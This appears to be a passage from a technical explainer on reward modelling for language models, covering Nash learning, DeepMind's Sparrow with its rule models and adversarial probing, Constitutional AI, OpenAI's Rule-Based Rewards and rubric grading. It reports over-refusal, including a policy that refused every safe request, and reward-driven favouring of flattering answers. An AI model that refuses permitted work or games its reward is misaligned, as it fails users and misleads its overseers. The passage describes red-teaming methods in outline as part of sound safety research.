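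This is probably partly because best-of-n only chooses among ordinary samples, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. A fixed test set contains few such responses. Another difference is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy learns from their size. Malik and colleagues cite work showing that the spread of a reward model's scores across a policy's own responses also affects training. If those responses all get nearly the same score, even a perfect ranking gives the policy little to learn from.

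### When preferences don't fit one score

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a shared score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a small example in which this fails. Three raters rank three responses:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | C | A | B |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | A | B | C |

Three raters can each rank A, B and C consistently and still produce majority preferences that no scores can reproduce. If raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and raters 1 and 2 prefer C to A, every comparison has a two-thirds majority. To match these majorities, A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible.

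If the training data covers the three pairs equally, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each pair. If nearly all the comparisons involve B, the scores change. A beats B two times in three, and B beats C equally often, so A's score ends up about 0.69 above B's and C's about 0.69 below. The reward model then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever preferences don't fit the formula, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developers sampled. This is another reason to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. The example doesn't show how often real raters' preferences form cycles.

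A policy with a higher average score can also lose more than half of its comparisons with another policy, even when the formula fits perfectly. For example, a policy that gives a response scoring 0 two times out of three and a response scoring 2.20 otherwise has an average of 0.73. A policy that always gives a response scoring 0.69 has a lower average but wins 50.5% of comparisons against the first. The response scoring 2.20 raises the first policy's average a great deal, but it can win only the third of comparisons in which it appears.

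### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. It doesn't have to score each response separately, so it can represent cyclic preferences. A generative reward model that reads both responses can too.

Without scores, training has nothing to maximise directly, so the researchers turn it into a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each receives the probability that its answer wins. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-rater example, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this approach to earlier work by Wang, Liu and Jin.

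In the Nash-MD algorithm, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference model. Its reward is its probability of winning minus a KL penalty. For a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for every response, this process provably converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They tried six blends of opponent, two of which lost to an ordinary RLHF policy. The best, which gave the reference model one-eighth of the weight, beat the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy that played only against itself won 48.9%, and one that played only against the instruction-tuned model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that either approach is better, since the results also depend on the quality of the preference model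 and the reward model. Results from a single AI judge also can't show whether the method serves people who disagree with each other.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that updates can be unstable in the simplest version, where the policy plays itself. The paper stabilises them with a proximal-point method, which solves a series of easier games, each anchored to the previous solution, and applies the method to language models.

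Munos and colleagues give another constructed example, in which groups disagree. In a version adapted to 100 people, 32 prefer A to B, 34 prefer B to C and 34 prefer C to A, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. B gets a slightly higher score than A or C, so a policy that only maximises reward always gives B. If two people change groups, making the sizes 34, 33 and 33, that policy always gives A. The Nash policy hardly changes. It gives A, B and C 34%, 34% and 32% of the time before the change, and 33%, 33% and 34% after it. The example leaves out the KL penalty used in ordinary RLHF. With that penalty, such a small difference in score would make the policy favour B without always choosing it.

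The Nash policy also doesn't help an ordinary minority. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% prefer a long one. A policy that always gives the short answer wins at least half the time against any mixture of the two, so it is the equilibrium, and the 40% never get the long answer they prefer. Even when preferences form a cycle and the policy mixes answers, it picks among them at random, regardless of who is asking.

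Serving both groups would require a reward that depends on the user, and researchers have started to build tests for this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how well reward models match individual preferences. The rank correlation between reward models' scores on this benchmark and their performance was 0.26 in best-of-n and 0.37 after PPO, compared with 0.14 or less for two existing datasets adapted for the purpose. These correlations are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the rankings covered only six reward models.

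## Rules judged by people in DeepMind's Sparrow

A preference label records which reply a rater preferred but not why. If a rater rejects a reply because it contains medical advice, the loss lowers the score of the whole reply, and the reward model can learn that the advice was the problem only from many similar choices. In September 2022, researchers at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published the first detailed attempt to ask people about the reasons separately. They trained a dialogue agent called Sparrow on people's preferences and on people's judgements of whether it had broken specific written rules.

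Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They started with Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, and a handwritten prompt that made it answer like an assistant. This prompted model was also the baseline.

DeepMind never released Sparrow as a public product. Its *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) called Sparrow a research model and proof of concept, and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher on the project, said much the same in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. By the following spring, DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis expected a wider release within the year, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023). Within weeks, Google launched a different chatbot, Bard, which it later renamed Gemini. Sparrow is still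 useful to study because its researchers measured preference and rule-following separately, and found that training for one could damage the other.

### What the raters did

Sparrow had 23 rules, each a short sentence in plain English. Various rules forbade threats, hateful or insulting comments, pretending to have a human identity, and giving medical or legal advice. A few concerned usefulness, such as staying on topic. The researchers based the list on published work about harms from language models and on conversations with experts. DeepMind described the rules as preliminary and thought a better set would need input from policymakers, social scientists, ethicists and the groups most affected.

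People judged Sparrow in two ways. In the preference task, a rater saw several possible replies at the same point in a conversation and chose the best. In adversarial probing, a participant received one rule and tried to make the model break it during a conversation. People then judged whether the model had broken that rule.

Probing produces rule violations that ordinary conversations rarely contain. Suppose a model insults one user in 10,000. A thousand ordinary conversations would probably contain no insults, so a classifier would have no examples of insults to learn from. If participants trying to provoke insults succeed a quarter of the time, a thousand conversations give about 250 examples, along with 750 in which the model did not insult the user despite provocation.

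Those 750 are also useful. Anthropic's red-teaming data contained few good answers to harmful requests, and every label in it was a comparison. When people judge whether a named rule was broken, they assess each conversation on its own, so one in which the model handles a hostile question well becomes an example of keeping the rule.

Sparrow could also search the web with Google and show an excerpt from a page alongside its reply. Raters in the preference task saw some replies with evidence and some without, so their choices also taught the preference model when a reply needed evidence. An excerpt makes a factual claim easier to judge because the rater can compare the claim with the text instead of researching the subject. Anthropic's workers had often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Sparrow's software retrieved each excerpt from a real page, although the page could still be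 wrong or irrelevant.

### A reward model that reads the rule

DeepMind trained an ordinary reward model on the preference choices and a second model, the rule model, on the probing conversations. The rule model takes a dialogue and the text of one rule, and outputs the probability that the agent broke that rule. It can check the same dialogue against another rule if given that rule's text instead, which makes it a *rule-conditional* reward model.

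Two alternatives are a separate classifier for every rule or a single classifier for harm in general. Separate classifiers would each learn from a small share of the data, and a harassment classifier couldn't use what an insult classifier had learned. A general harm classifier would use all the data, but its score wouldn't show which rule was broken, and developers couldn't drop or change one rule without relabelling. Glaese and colleagues found that asking about each rule separately made the reward models more efficient.

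Because the rule is part of the input, a developer can in theory add a new rule by writing a sentence. But Sparrow's labels covered only its own rules, which gave the model little basis for judging responses against unfamiliar ones. Later researchers aimed directly for the ability to apply unfamiliar rules. *RewardAnything* (2025) defines the task as a scoring function S(P, Q, X), where P is any written principle, Q is the prompt and X is a response, and requires the model to generalise to principles it hasn't seen. A principle may also combine several criteria and specify which takes priority.

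*RLBFF* (2025) stays closer to Sparrow's yes-or-no questions. Its dataset has about 33,000 principles attached to responses, of which 1,414 are distinct. To test reward models, it uses unpublished human labels from the HelpSteer3-Preference project, which record things such as whether a response contains incorrect information, repeats itself or leaves out key information. Each test item pairs a response that satisfies a principle with one that doesn't. A model that compares the two has to identify the right one in both orders, so independent random guesses would succeed a quarter of the time.

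The test includes only labels on which all three annotators agreed. This guards against labelling mistakes but also removes the difficult cases, and some of Sparrow's rules consist largely of difficult cases. People can usually agree on whether a response repeats itself, but they agree less often on whether a remark about a nationality is a stereotype. A good result on this test would therefore be weak evidence that a model understands the stereotype rule.

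### Combining the two scores to choose a reply

The simplest use of the two models was reranking. Sparrow generated eight candidate replies, half of them with evidence, and the software sent the one with the highest combined score. This is best-of-n with a more complicated reward. The formula was

score = e^r / (e^r + e^m) × (k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the candidate's preference score, m is the average preference score, and each k is the probability that the candidate follows one of the n rules, computed as one minus the rule model's output. The first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability that the candidate would beat a reply with an average score. The second is the geometric mean of the k values.

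A candidate might have a preference score 1 above average and probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 of keeping three rules. The first factor is then e/(e + 1), or 0.73. The second is the cube root of the product of the three probabilities, which is the cube root of 0.405, or 0.74. Multiplying the two factors gives a score of about 0.54. A candidate with an average preference score and a probability of 0.9 for every rule scores lower, at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

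If a clear violation lowers the third probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the geometric mean drops to 0.34 and the first candidate's score to 0.25. An ordinary average of the same three probabilities would still be 0.62, so a single bad violation lowers the geometric mean much more.

That protection weakens as the list of rules grows. Suppose the formula covers 23 rules, and a candidate reply has a 0.99 probability of keeping each of 22 rules but a 0.05 probability of keeping the last. The geometric mean is 0.87. If people like the reply as much as the first candidate in the example, its score is 0.64. A reply of average appeal that has a 0.99 probability of keeping each rule scores 0.50, so the software would send the reply that almost certainly breaks a rule.

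A developer could use the lowest rule-keeping probability instead of the mean, which would cut the rule-breaking reply's score to 0.04. But then a single unreliable rule judgement could be enough to reject any reply. These figures are calculated from the formula alone. How often real candidates have scores like these depends on the rule model and on how strongly popularity and rule-breaking are correlated.

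### Training on both rewards

Reranking costs eight replies' worth of computing for each one the user sees. Glaese and colleagues therefore also trained the policy by reinforcement learning, after fine-tuning it on dialogues from the data they had collected. The reward for a reply was

reward = normalised preference score + mean rule score + checks on validity and length

The preference score needs normalising because it has no fixed zero, whereas a probability always lies between 0 and 1. For example, if preference scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a reply with a score of 6 is one standard deviation above average and would contribute 1. With the three rule probabilities from the earlier example, the mean rule score is 0.77, which brings the total to 1.77 before the last term. That term comes from ordinary code that checks the output's format and discourages long replies.

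Because the rewards are added, a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. In this example, the policy could lose 0.3 on the mean rule score and recover it by raising the preference reward by 0.3 of a standard deviation. Because the rule score is averaged over 23 rules, it falls by only about 0.04 when one rule goes from almost certainly kept to almost certainly broken.

The researchers updated the policy with an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second output that predicts the reward. If the critic predicts 1.5, training makes a reply that receives 1.77 more probable and one that receives 1.2 less probable.

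Each training example was a single turn in a conversation. Some conversations began with questions from a dataset or hostile questions written by a language model, and others came from people's exchanges with the model, including probing conversations. To get longer conversations, the researchers used self-play, in which the same model writes both the user's turns and Sparrow's. The software adds each new turn to the conversation, and a later training example continues from there. With self-play, the researchers didn't have to pay people to hold long dialogues, but a simulated user may never use the tricks a person would try.

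The final version used both methods. The trained policy wrote the eight candidates, and the reranker chose among them.

### Preference against rule-keeping

Participants who tried to make this version of Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. According to DeepMind, the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often under similar attacks. The violation rate means little without a measure of usefulness, because a model could reach 0% by refusing to say anything. Raters also preferred Sparrow to the baselines, so it had not merely become unhelpful.

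The test behind the 8% figure mostly measured resistance to familiar attacks, because the testers were study participants and Sparrow had trained on conversations with people doing the same task. The figure doesn't estimate how often Sparrow would break rules in ordinary use, where most people aren't trying to provoke anything, and it doesn't set a limit on what a determined attacker could do. It also counts all violations equally, so a threat counts the same as a claim to enjoy the seaside.

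Glaese and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one part of the system to see what it contributed. When they trained the policy on the preference reward alone, probers got it to break the rules more often. The preference data alone had therefore not taught the policy the rules, even though raters were free to reject any reply that broke one.

For example, a user describes a rash and asks what to put on it. One reply names a cream, and another suggests seeing a doctor. A rater asked only which reply is best may well choose the cream because it answers the question, and that choice rewards a reply that breaks the rule on medical advice. Similarly, a rater may prefer a chatbot that plays along when a lonely user asks about its childhood, though this also breaks a rule. In both cases the rater's view of a good reply conflicts with the rule, and more careful rating wouldn't remove the conflict.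 The experiment doesn't address whether the rule or the rater is right.

Training on both rewards improved Sparrow's compliance with most of the rules, but Glaese and colleagues saw no meaningful change for the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. One reason they suggested was that Sparrow often found search results that seemed to justify a forbidden reply, such as a web page with medical advice or a stereotyped opinion. Another was that they had collected less training data for some rules than for others.

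The first reason points to a conflict between Sparrow's two main additions, evidence and rules. Evidence makes a reply more convincing to raters, but a well-supported reply can still break a rule. For example, advice about a rash is more reliable when it draws on a respectable hospital's page, but it is still medical advice. More data might fix the second problem, while the first may require deciding what the rule is meant to prevent.

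### What the evidence score measures

When Sparrow answered factual questions with evidence, raters judged its answers both plausible and supported 78% of the time, much more often than the baselines' answers. An answer is plausible if it is a reasonable response to the question, and supported if the excerpt given as evidence contains enough to back it up.

An answer can be both "plausible" and "supported" but still false. For example, if Sparrow quotes an outdated page on the population of Lagos and repeats its figure correctly, the answer meets both criteria. DeepMind explained that it had participants judge these criteria because correctness is harder to check, even for experts. Sparrow still made up facts and sometimes wandered off topic.

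Asking whether a source supports an answer is sensible when the raters aren't experts, because the question is easier to judge, and it catches answers that contradict their own sources. But the risk of error then comes from the search results instead of the model's memory. A policy trained on these judgements learns to give answers that some page supports, rather than to find the best page, and on a controversial question some page usually supports any given answer.

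### Specific rules and general ones

Writing and probing 23 rules is a lot of work, so Glaese and colleagues tested whether one general rule against harmful statements could replace them. They compared conversations in which participants tried to make the model break the general rule with conversations in which they targeted specific rules. With only the general rule, participants concentrated on some harms and barely explored others, such as medical advice. Raters also agreed more often about whether the model had broken a specific rule than about whether it had said something harmful.

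Both results make sense. Most people told to make a chatbot say something harmful think of abuse before they think of dosage instructions. A rater who has to decide what counts as harm will apply a personal standard, which was one possible cause of the low agreement in Anthropic's data.

A later Google DeepMind project, which included some of the Sparrow researchers, developed probing by rule much further. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with an unnamed model in January 2024. For each conversation, software generated instructions specifying a rule from a content policy, how aggressive to be, and a use to imitate, such as looking for information. Participants also had to choose a topic before starting. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions could specify the target's gender, race or both.

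Two annotators used a four-point scale to rate whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If they were two or more points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations before giving a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, whereas NVIDIA dropped the outlying scores for HelpSteer3-Preference. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and people from the targeted group judged most of the attacks on that group. Weidinger and colleagues report that this matching produced more sensitive annotations, which matters for a rule like the one on stereotypes, where Sparrow had failed to improve.

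The STAR researchers also claim that generated instructions lead to better coverage, but the evidence for this is weaker. They sorted conversations from STAR, two earlier red-teaming projects and a set of user complaints into 20 clusters by meaning, and judged from a map that STAR's were widely spread. The counts look less favourable, because STAR's three largest clusters hold 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic's red-teaming and 43% for a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference. STAR's three are about bias involving women, racism and medicine, all subjects its instructions named. So the instructions did steer people towards the subjects the researchers wanted, but this doesn't show that they widened coverage.

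Such steering can miss problems that real users complain about. About 30% of the conversations users had flagged were in a cluster on advice and recommendations, compared with only 1% of STAR's. Many of those complaints may concern poor answers that break no rule, but probing by rule can only find failures that someone has written a rule about.

More specific instructions may not always work better, either. In simulations with automated testers, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that the broadest and the most specific targets both led to more successful attacks than targets in between.

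### Biases that no single reply reveals

Sparrow's rules each apply to a single conversation, which a person can read and judge, but some harms appear only across many conversations. If a model writes a thousand stories about nurses and makes the nurse a woman in 990 of them, a rater reading any one story would find no breach of the rule against stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues call this a distributional harm and tested for it separately.

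One test used questions about two people from different social groups. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, the model might be told that a grandfather and his grandson were outside a shop trying to book a taxi on a phone, then asked who was struggling with it. The correct response is that there isn't enough information. A biased model names the grandfather more often than the grandson.

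Reinforcement learning made Sparrow more biased on questions like this. The trained model was less likely to answer that it couldn't tell, and when it picked someone, its choices tended to match the stereotype. The preference reward may have contributed, since raters who want an answer to their question have little reason to choose "I don't know".

The rule model couldn't correct this bias because it scores one dialogue at a time, and no single answer shows the pattern. A stricter rule against stereotypes would have the same limitation. To penalise the bias, a reward would have to compare many replies, for instance by swapping the grandfather and grandson and checking whether the answer changes.

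## Rules and checklists graded by language models

DeepMind had people annotate more than 14,000 conversations to train Sparrow on its rules, according to *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). Later methods give much of this work to code or to a language model, and they use written rules to train the policy in several ways. A program can check a rule directly, a language model can use it to write or label training examples, or a grader can apply it to every response while the policy trains.

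### Rules that code can check

Ordinary code checked the format and length of Sparrow's replies. Such code can also look for a required phrase, and it gives the same result every time it checks the same text.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks in two ways. The first adds them to the reward, as +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, multiplied by a constant. The second is a gate, which rejects any response that fails. Suppose the constant is 0.5 and a user asks for a story of under 300 words that mentions a lighthouse. A 400-word story that mentions the lighthouse and has a quality score of 0.6 gets 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6. A story that meets both conditions but has a quality score of only 0.2 gets 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2. A gate would reject the first story however high its quality score. But if every response fails the gate early in training, they all get the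 same reward and the policy has nothing to learn from.

A language model could check these rules too, but it may be bad at it. When Jia and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the judge, it scored 92.9% on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 but 26.9% on the precise instructions part, which covers rules such as avoiding a particular letter.

Code checks only surface features of a text, such as whether a story contains the word "lighthouse". A story with the word stuck on the end would pass that check, and no simple program can detect whether a refusal is rude.

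### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers still wanted an assistant that would explain its refusals, but in *Constitutional AI* they wanted to train it without people labelling harmful replies. They began with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it would help with nearly anything. In one of their examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.

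The software then adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that reply. The model writes a critique, saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The software next adds an instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the model writes a new one advising against the hacking and warning of legal trouble. The software can repeat both steps on the new reply, each time drawing a principle at random from the list the researchers call a constitution.

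The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the original prompts and final revisions, leaving out the critiques. This is ordinary instruction tuning, except that a model wrote the examples. The fine-tuning also makes the next stage easier, because reinforcement learning can reward good replies only if the policy sometimes produces them.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A language model reads both, along with one of the principles, and answers a multiple-choice question about which reply fits the principle better. Its answers become the harmlessness labels. The researchers train one reward model on these labels and human comparisons for helpfulness, then train the policy against it. The constitution affects the policy through the rewritten examples and the labels, but its text isn't used during reinforcement learning.

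The constitution had only about ten principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. To test whether a model could do the labelling, they wrote 217 difficult comparisons, mostly about subtle harms, and added them to 221 older ones. Larger models did better, especially when they reasoned in writing first, and came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Replies that the model revised after a critique were less harmful than replies it revised without one.

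Crowdworkers preferred the final policy to one trained on Anthropic's earlier human labels for harmlessness, and the final policy was also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. But those human labels came from the red-teaming task that had rewarded flat refusals, while crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer the less evasive reply when two were equally harmless. The experiment therefore compared AI labels made with good instructions to human labels made with poor ones, and people applying the same ten principles might have done just as well.

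Anthropic's researchers also argue that a constitution is more transparent than preference data, since nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize them. The principles are transparent, but their effects on the model are less so. Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, object that telling a model to choose the less harmful response leaves the definition of harm to the model. A company that runs a chatbot needs to specify which requests the model should refuse and how.

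Google's work on AI feedback, described earlier, adopted the labelling half of the method. Other researchers made the criteria narrower. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a criterion atomic if the grader only has to answer yes or no, and they classify OpenAI's rules and the later checklist methods as atomic.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

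Mu and colleagues started from two written policies. The first classifies requests involving erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice or self-harm. The second specifies how the model should respond to each type of request. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who mentions wanting to die should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's feelings and declines to describe methods. The model should comply with requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

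The researchers broke these policies into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. One proposition is that the response contains a short apology. Others are that it criticises the user's values and that it provides at least part of what the user asked for. They found that language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy.

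For each proposition, the grader reads a description of the policy, some examples and the response, and can answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers take the probability of "yes" as a number between 0 and 1. They also multiply the probabilities of related propositions together to estimate how likely the response is to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to forbidden. This gives 18 to 23 numbers per response, depending on whether the model should comply or refuse. The total reward is

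R = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where each φ is one of these numbers and each w is its weight. The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model whose training data contained no unsafe requests. On requests that called for a refusal, that model did not separate good refusals from forbidden answers.

Sparrow's reward simply averaged the rules. Mu and colleagues instead fitted the weights so that the total would put responses in the right order. A language model wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and an answer with the forbidden content. For every pair in which the policy ranks one response above the other, the loss is

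loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse response) − R(better response))

This is a hinge loss. It falls to zero once the better response leads by at least 1, and after that the pair no longer affects the weights.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to a forbidden answer and 0.5 to a good refusal. Without the rules, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the fitted weights add −1.5 to the forbidden answer and +1.5 to the refusal, the totals become 0.5 and 2.0. The sum inside the brackets is then 1 + 0.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, so the loss is 0.

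The weights multiply the grader's probabilities, so the result depends on the grader. Suppose each adjustment in this example comes from one proposition with a weight of magnitude 1.5. If the grader gives only a 0.2 probability that the forbidden answer contains forbidden content, the penalty shrinks to 0.3 and the answer's total is 1.7. If it also gives only a 0.5 probability that the refusal is ideal, the refusal's total is 1.25, and the policy would learn to prefer the forbidden answer.

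The project needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which the researchers labelled themselves and used to adjust the grader's prompts and measure its accuracy. The smallest grader was right 44% of the time, worse than chance. The next two sizes reached 68% and 75%, and the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, reached 94%. The 94% figure may be slightly too high, since the researchers tuned the prompts by hand on the same set of labels. Policies trained with larger graders were about equally safe but refused fewer harmless requests.

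### Safety against over-refusal

For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a policy on human safety ratings. Annotators who had worked on similar prompts for months rated four responses to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 7. Researchers from the project then judged the policies' responses without knowing which policy had produced them. They counted 283 requests that the policy should have answered and 70 that it should have refused.

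| Safety training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based policy refused about 3% of safe requests, while the policy trained on human ratings refused about 15%. But the human-data policy was safer, and the difference matters more than it appears to from the first column. The percentages in that column fit a total of about 330 responses, which would include those to harmless requests, so the rule-based policy gave nine forbidden responses. If all nine came from the 70 requests it should have refused, it failed on roughly one in eight of them.

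A larger automatic test, using 790 real requests that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe, suggests a lower failure rate. Three automatic checkers rated 95–96% of the rule-based policy's responses safe, compared with about 99% or more for the human-data policy and 69–86% for the policy without safety training. Whether the rule-based policy is better depends on how many refused safe questions a developer would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

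The human-data result of 84.7% came after the researchers corrected the reward model's training data. The first version of the policy refused every safe request in the test. Annotators were told to collect varied responses, but they included a low-scoring refusal for only a third of the safe requests. Across the safety data, refusals therefore appeared as good responses three times as often as bad ones. These comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data, enough for it to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by including a refusal, from a list of about 50, among the low-scoring responses to every safe request.

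This failure shows an advantage of grading during training. A reward model learns a rule only if its comparisons illustrate it, whereas a grader can penalise an unnecessary refusal whenever the policy writes one, even if nobody foresaw it. Part of the gap in the table may therefore exist because a balanced set of comparisons is hard to assemble. Some of the gap also came from raters' misjudgements. In one experiment, some annotators favoured responses that gave people at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other regions.

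Mu and colleagues also added the rule reward to an overly cautious reward model trained on human ratings. This cut a medium-sized policy's refusals of safe requests by about 16 percentage points. When they cut the human data to 518 responses, the amount the rule-based method used, the policy trained on human data got worse on both measures.

The rule-based policy also benefited from initial fine-tuning on the ideal responses that the language model had written. When the researchers skipped this step, the policy refused more safe requests. The method suits safety unusually well because good refusals look much alike. The researchers expect it to be harder to apply to tasks like essay writing, where they suggest using rules for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities like coherence.

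### A rubric for each prompt

Answers to ordinary requests vary more than refusals do. A good packing list and a good explanation of a court ruling, for example, share few checkable features, so a rubric lists weighted criteria for a single prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used such rubrics in training and called the method Rubrics as Rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each instruction into a checklist.

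The usual formula is in Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of grading:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a winter hike. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to including warm waterproof layers, 3 to keeping the total under 12 kilograms and 2 to grouping the items by use. A response that meets the first and third criteria gets a reward of (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. A criterion can also have a negative weight. If unsafe advice about stoves has a weight of −4 and the response contains some, the reward falls to (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3. The toolkit sets any result below zero to zero.

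Rao and Callison-Burch call the grader separately for each criterion, because when a grader sees the whole list, its judgment of one criterion may affect its judgment of the others. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) describes the grader in Rubrics as Rewards as reading the entire rubric and giving one score between 0 and 1. This takes fewer calls, but the developer can't see which criterion lowered the score.

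*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares checklists with a single overall score. All the policies started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and were trained by DPO on preference pairs, but the labels came from different sources. Xu and colleagues took many of the results from earlier papers.

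| Source of the labels | IFEval | InfoBench | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| Scalar reward model (Skywork) | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 |
| Scalar reward model (ArmoRM) | 76.0 | 83.5 | 43.2 |
| Language model without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 39.4 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 44.1 |
| Learned rubrics | 80.4 | 83.7 | 51.7 |

Training with checklists did better than training with any single overall score on both IFEval, which tests instructions that code can check, and InfoBench, which tests more open-ended ones. The InfoBench lead is uncertain, however. When Xu and colleagues reran that test, the checklist policy scored 81.5 and the untrained model 76.0. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a language model picks the better of two answers to a general request, training with the Skywork reward model beat training with checklists by almost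 four points. A checklist made from an instruction covers what the user asked for, but not the things people like without asking.

Graders make mistakes on individual criteria as well. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash make 819 yes-or-no decisions about students' chemistry answers. It agreed with the human markers on 78.0% of them, or 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. In another test, two graders judged long research reports against expert-written criteria. They agreed 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria about critical analysis and 14–15% of those about depth or listing the right items.

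The graders also differed in leniency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one company's reports an average score of 0.62, while Gemini 3 Flash gave the same reports 0.77. Leniency does little harm in training if it raises the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally, because common algorithms compare those responses with one another. Errors about which response meets a criterion do more harm because they change which response the policy learns from.

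### Pairwise, learned and changing rubrics

Jia and colleagues, at Alibaba, have a language model without special training write a new rubric for each pair of responses and judge the pair by it. The model lists the differences between the two responses, then turns them into weighted criteria. On each criterion, it scores the first response against the second from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and ordinary code computes the weighted average. With weights of 5, 3 and 2 and scores of +1, −2 and 0, the result is (5 − 6)/10 = −0.1, a slight preference for the second response. The model follows a general guide, the meta-rubric, which covers how to choose criteria and which faults to treat as unacceptable.

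Listing the differences between responses before writing the rubric seems to help. On RewardBench 2, the full method scored 90.7, compared with 88.9 without this step and 86.2 when the judge wrote the rubric from the prompt alone. In reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 68.4 over five benchmarks with a scalar reward model, 69.4 with rubrics applied to one response at a time, and 71.3 with pairwise rubrics.

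The results behind those averages varied widely. Nearly three quarters of the gain over the scalar reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, the score fell by one point. The rubric judge also had 235 billion parameters, so some of the gain may come from the judge's power. The comparison between the two rubric methods is better evidence that judging in pairs helps.

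Xu and colleagues train a model to write the rubrics. Their rubric writer sees only the prompt, and a separate judge uses the rubric to choose between two responses. If the choice matches the known preference label, the rubric writer gets a reward of 1; otherwise, it gets 0. The two models take turns learning, starting with the judge, because a poor judge would give the rubric writer misleading rewards. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on reward-model tests from 74.8% to 72.4%.

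In one of the paper's examples, a user mentions armed conflict and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. Two other judge models lost track of the question, with one reaching no decision and the other choosing a response that never mentioned thumb wars. The learned rubric began with a strict requirement to say whether a thumb war is violent, which led the judge to the right response. DPO with these rubrics gave the best chat results in the table above. But the method rewards a rubric for reproducing existing preference labels, so if raters liked long or flattering answers, the rubric writer could learn criteria that favour such answers.

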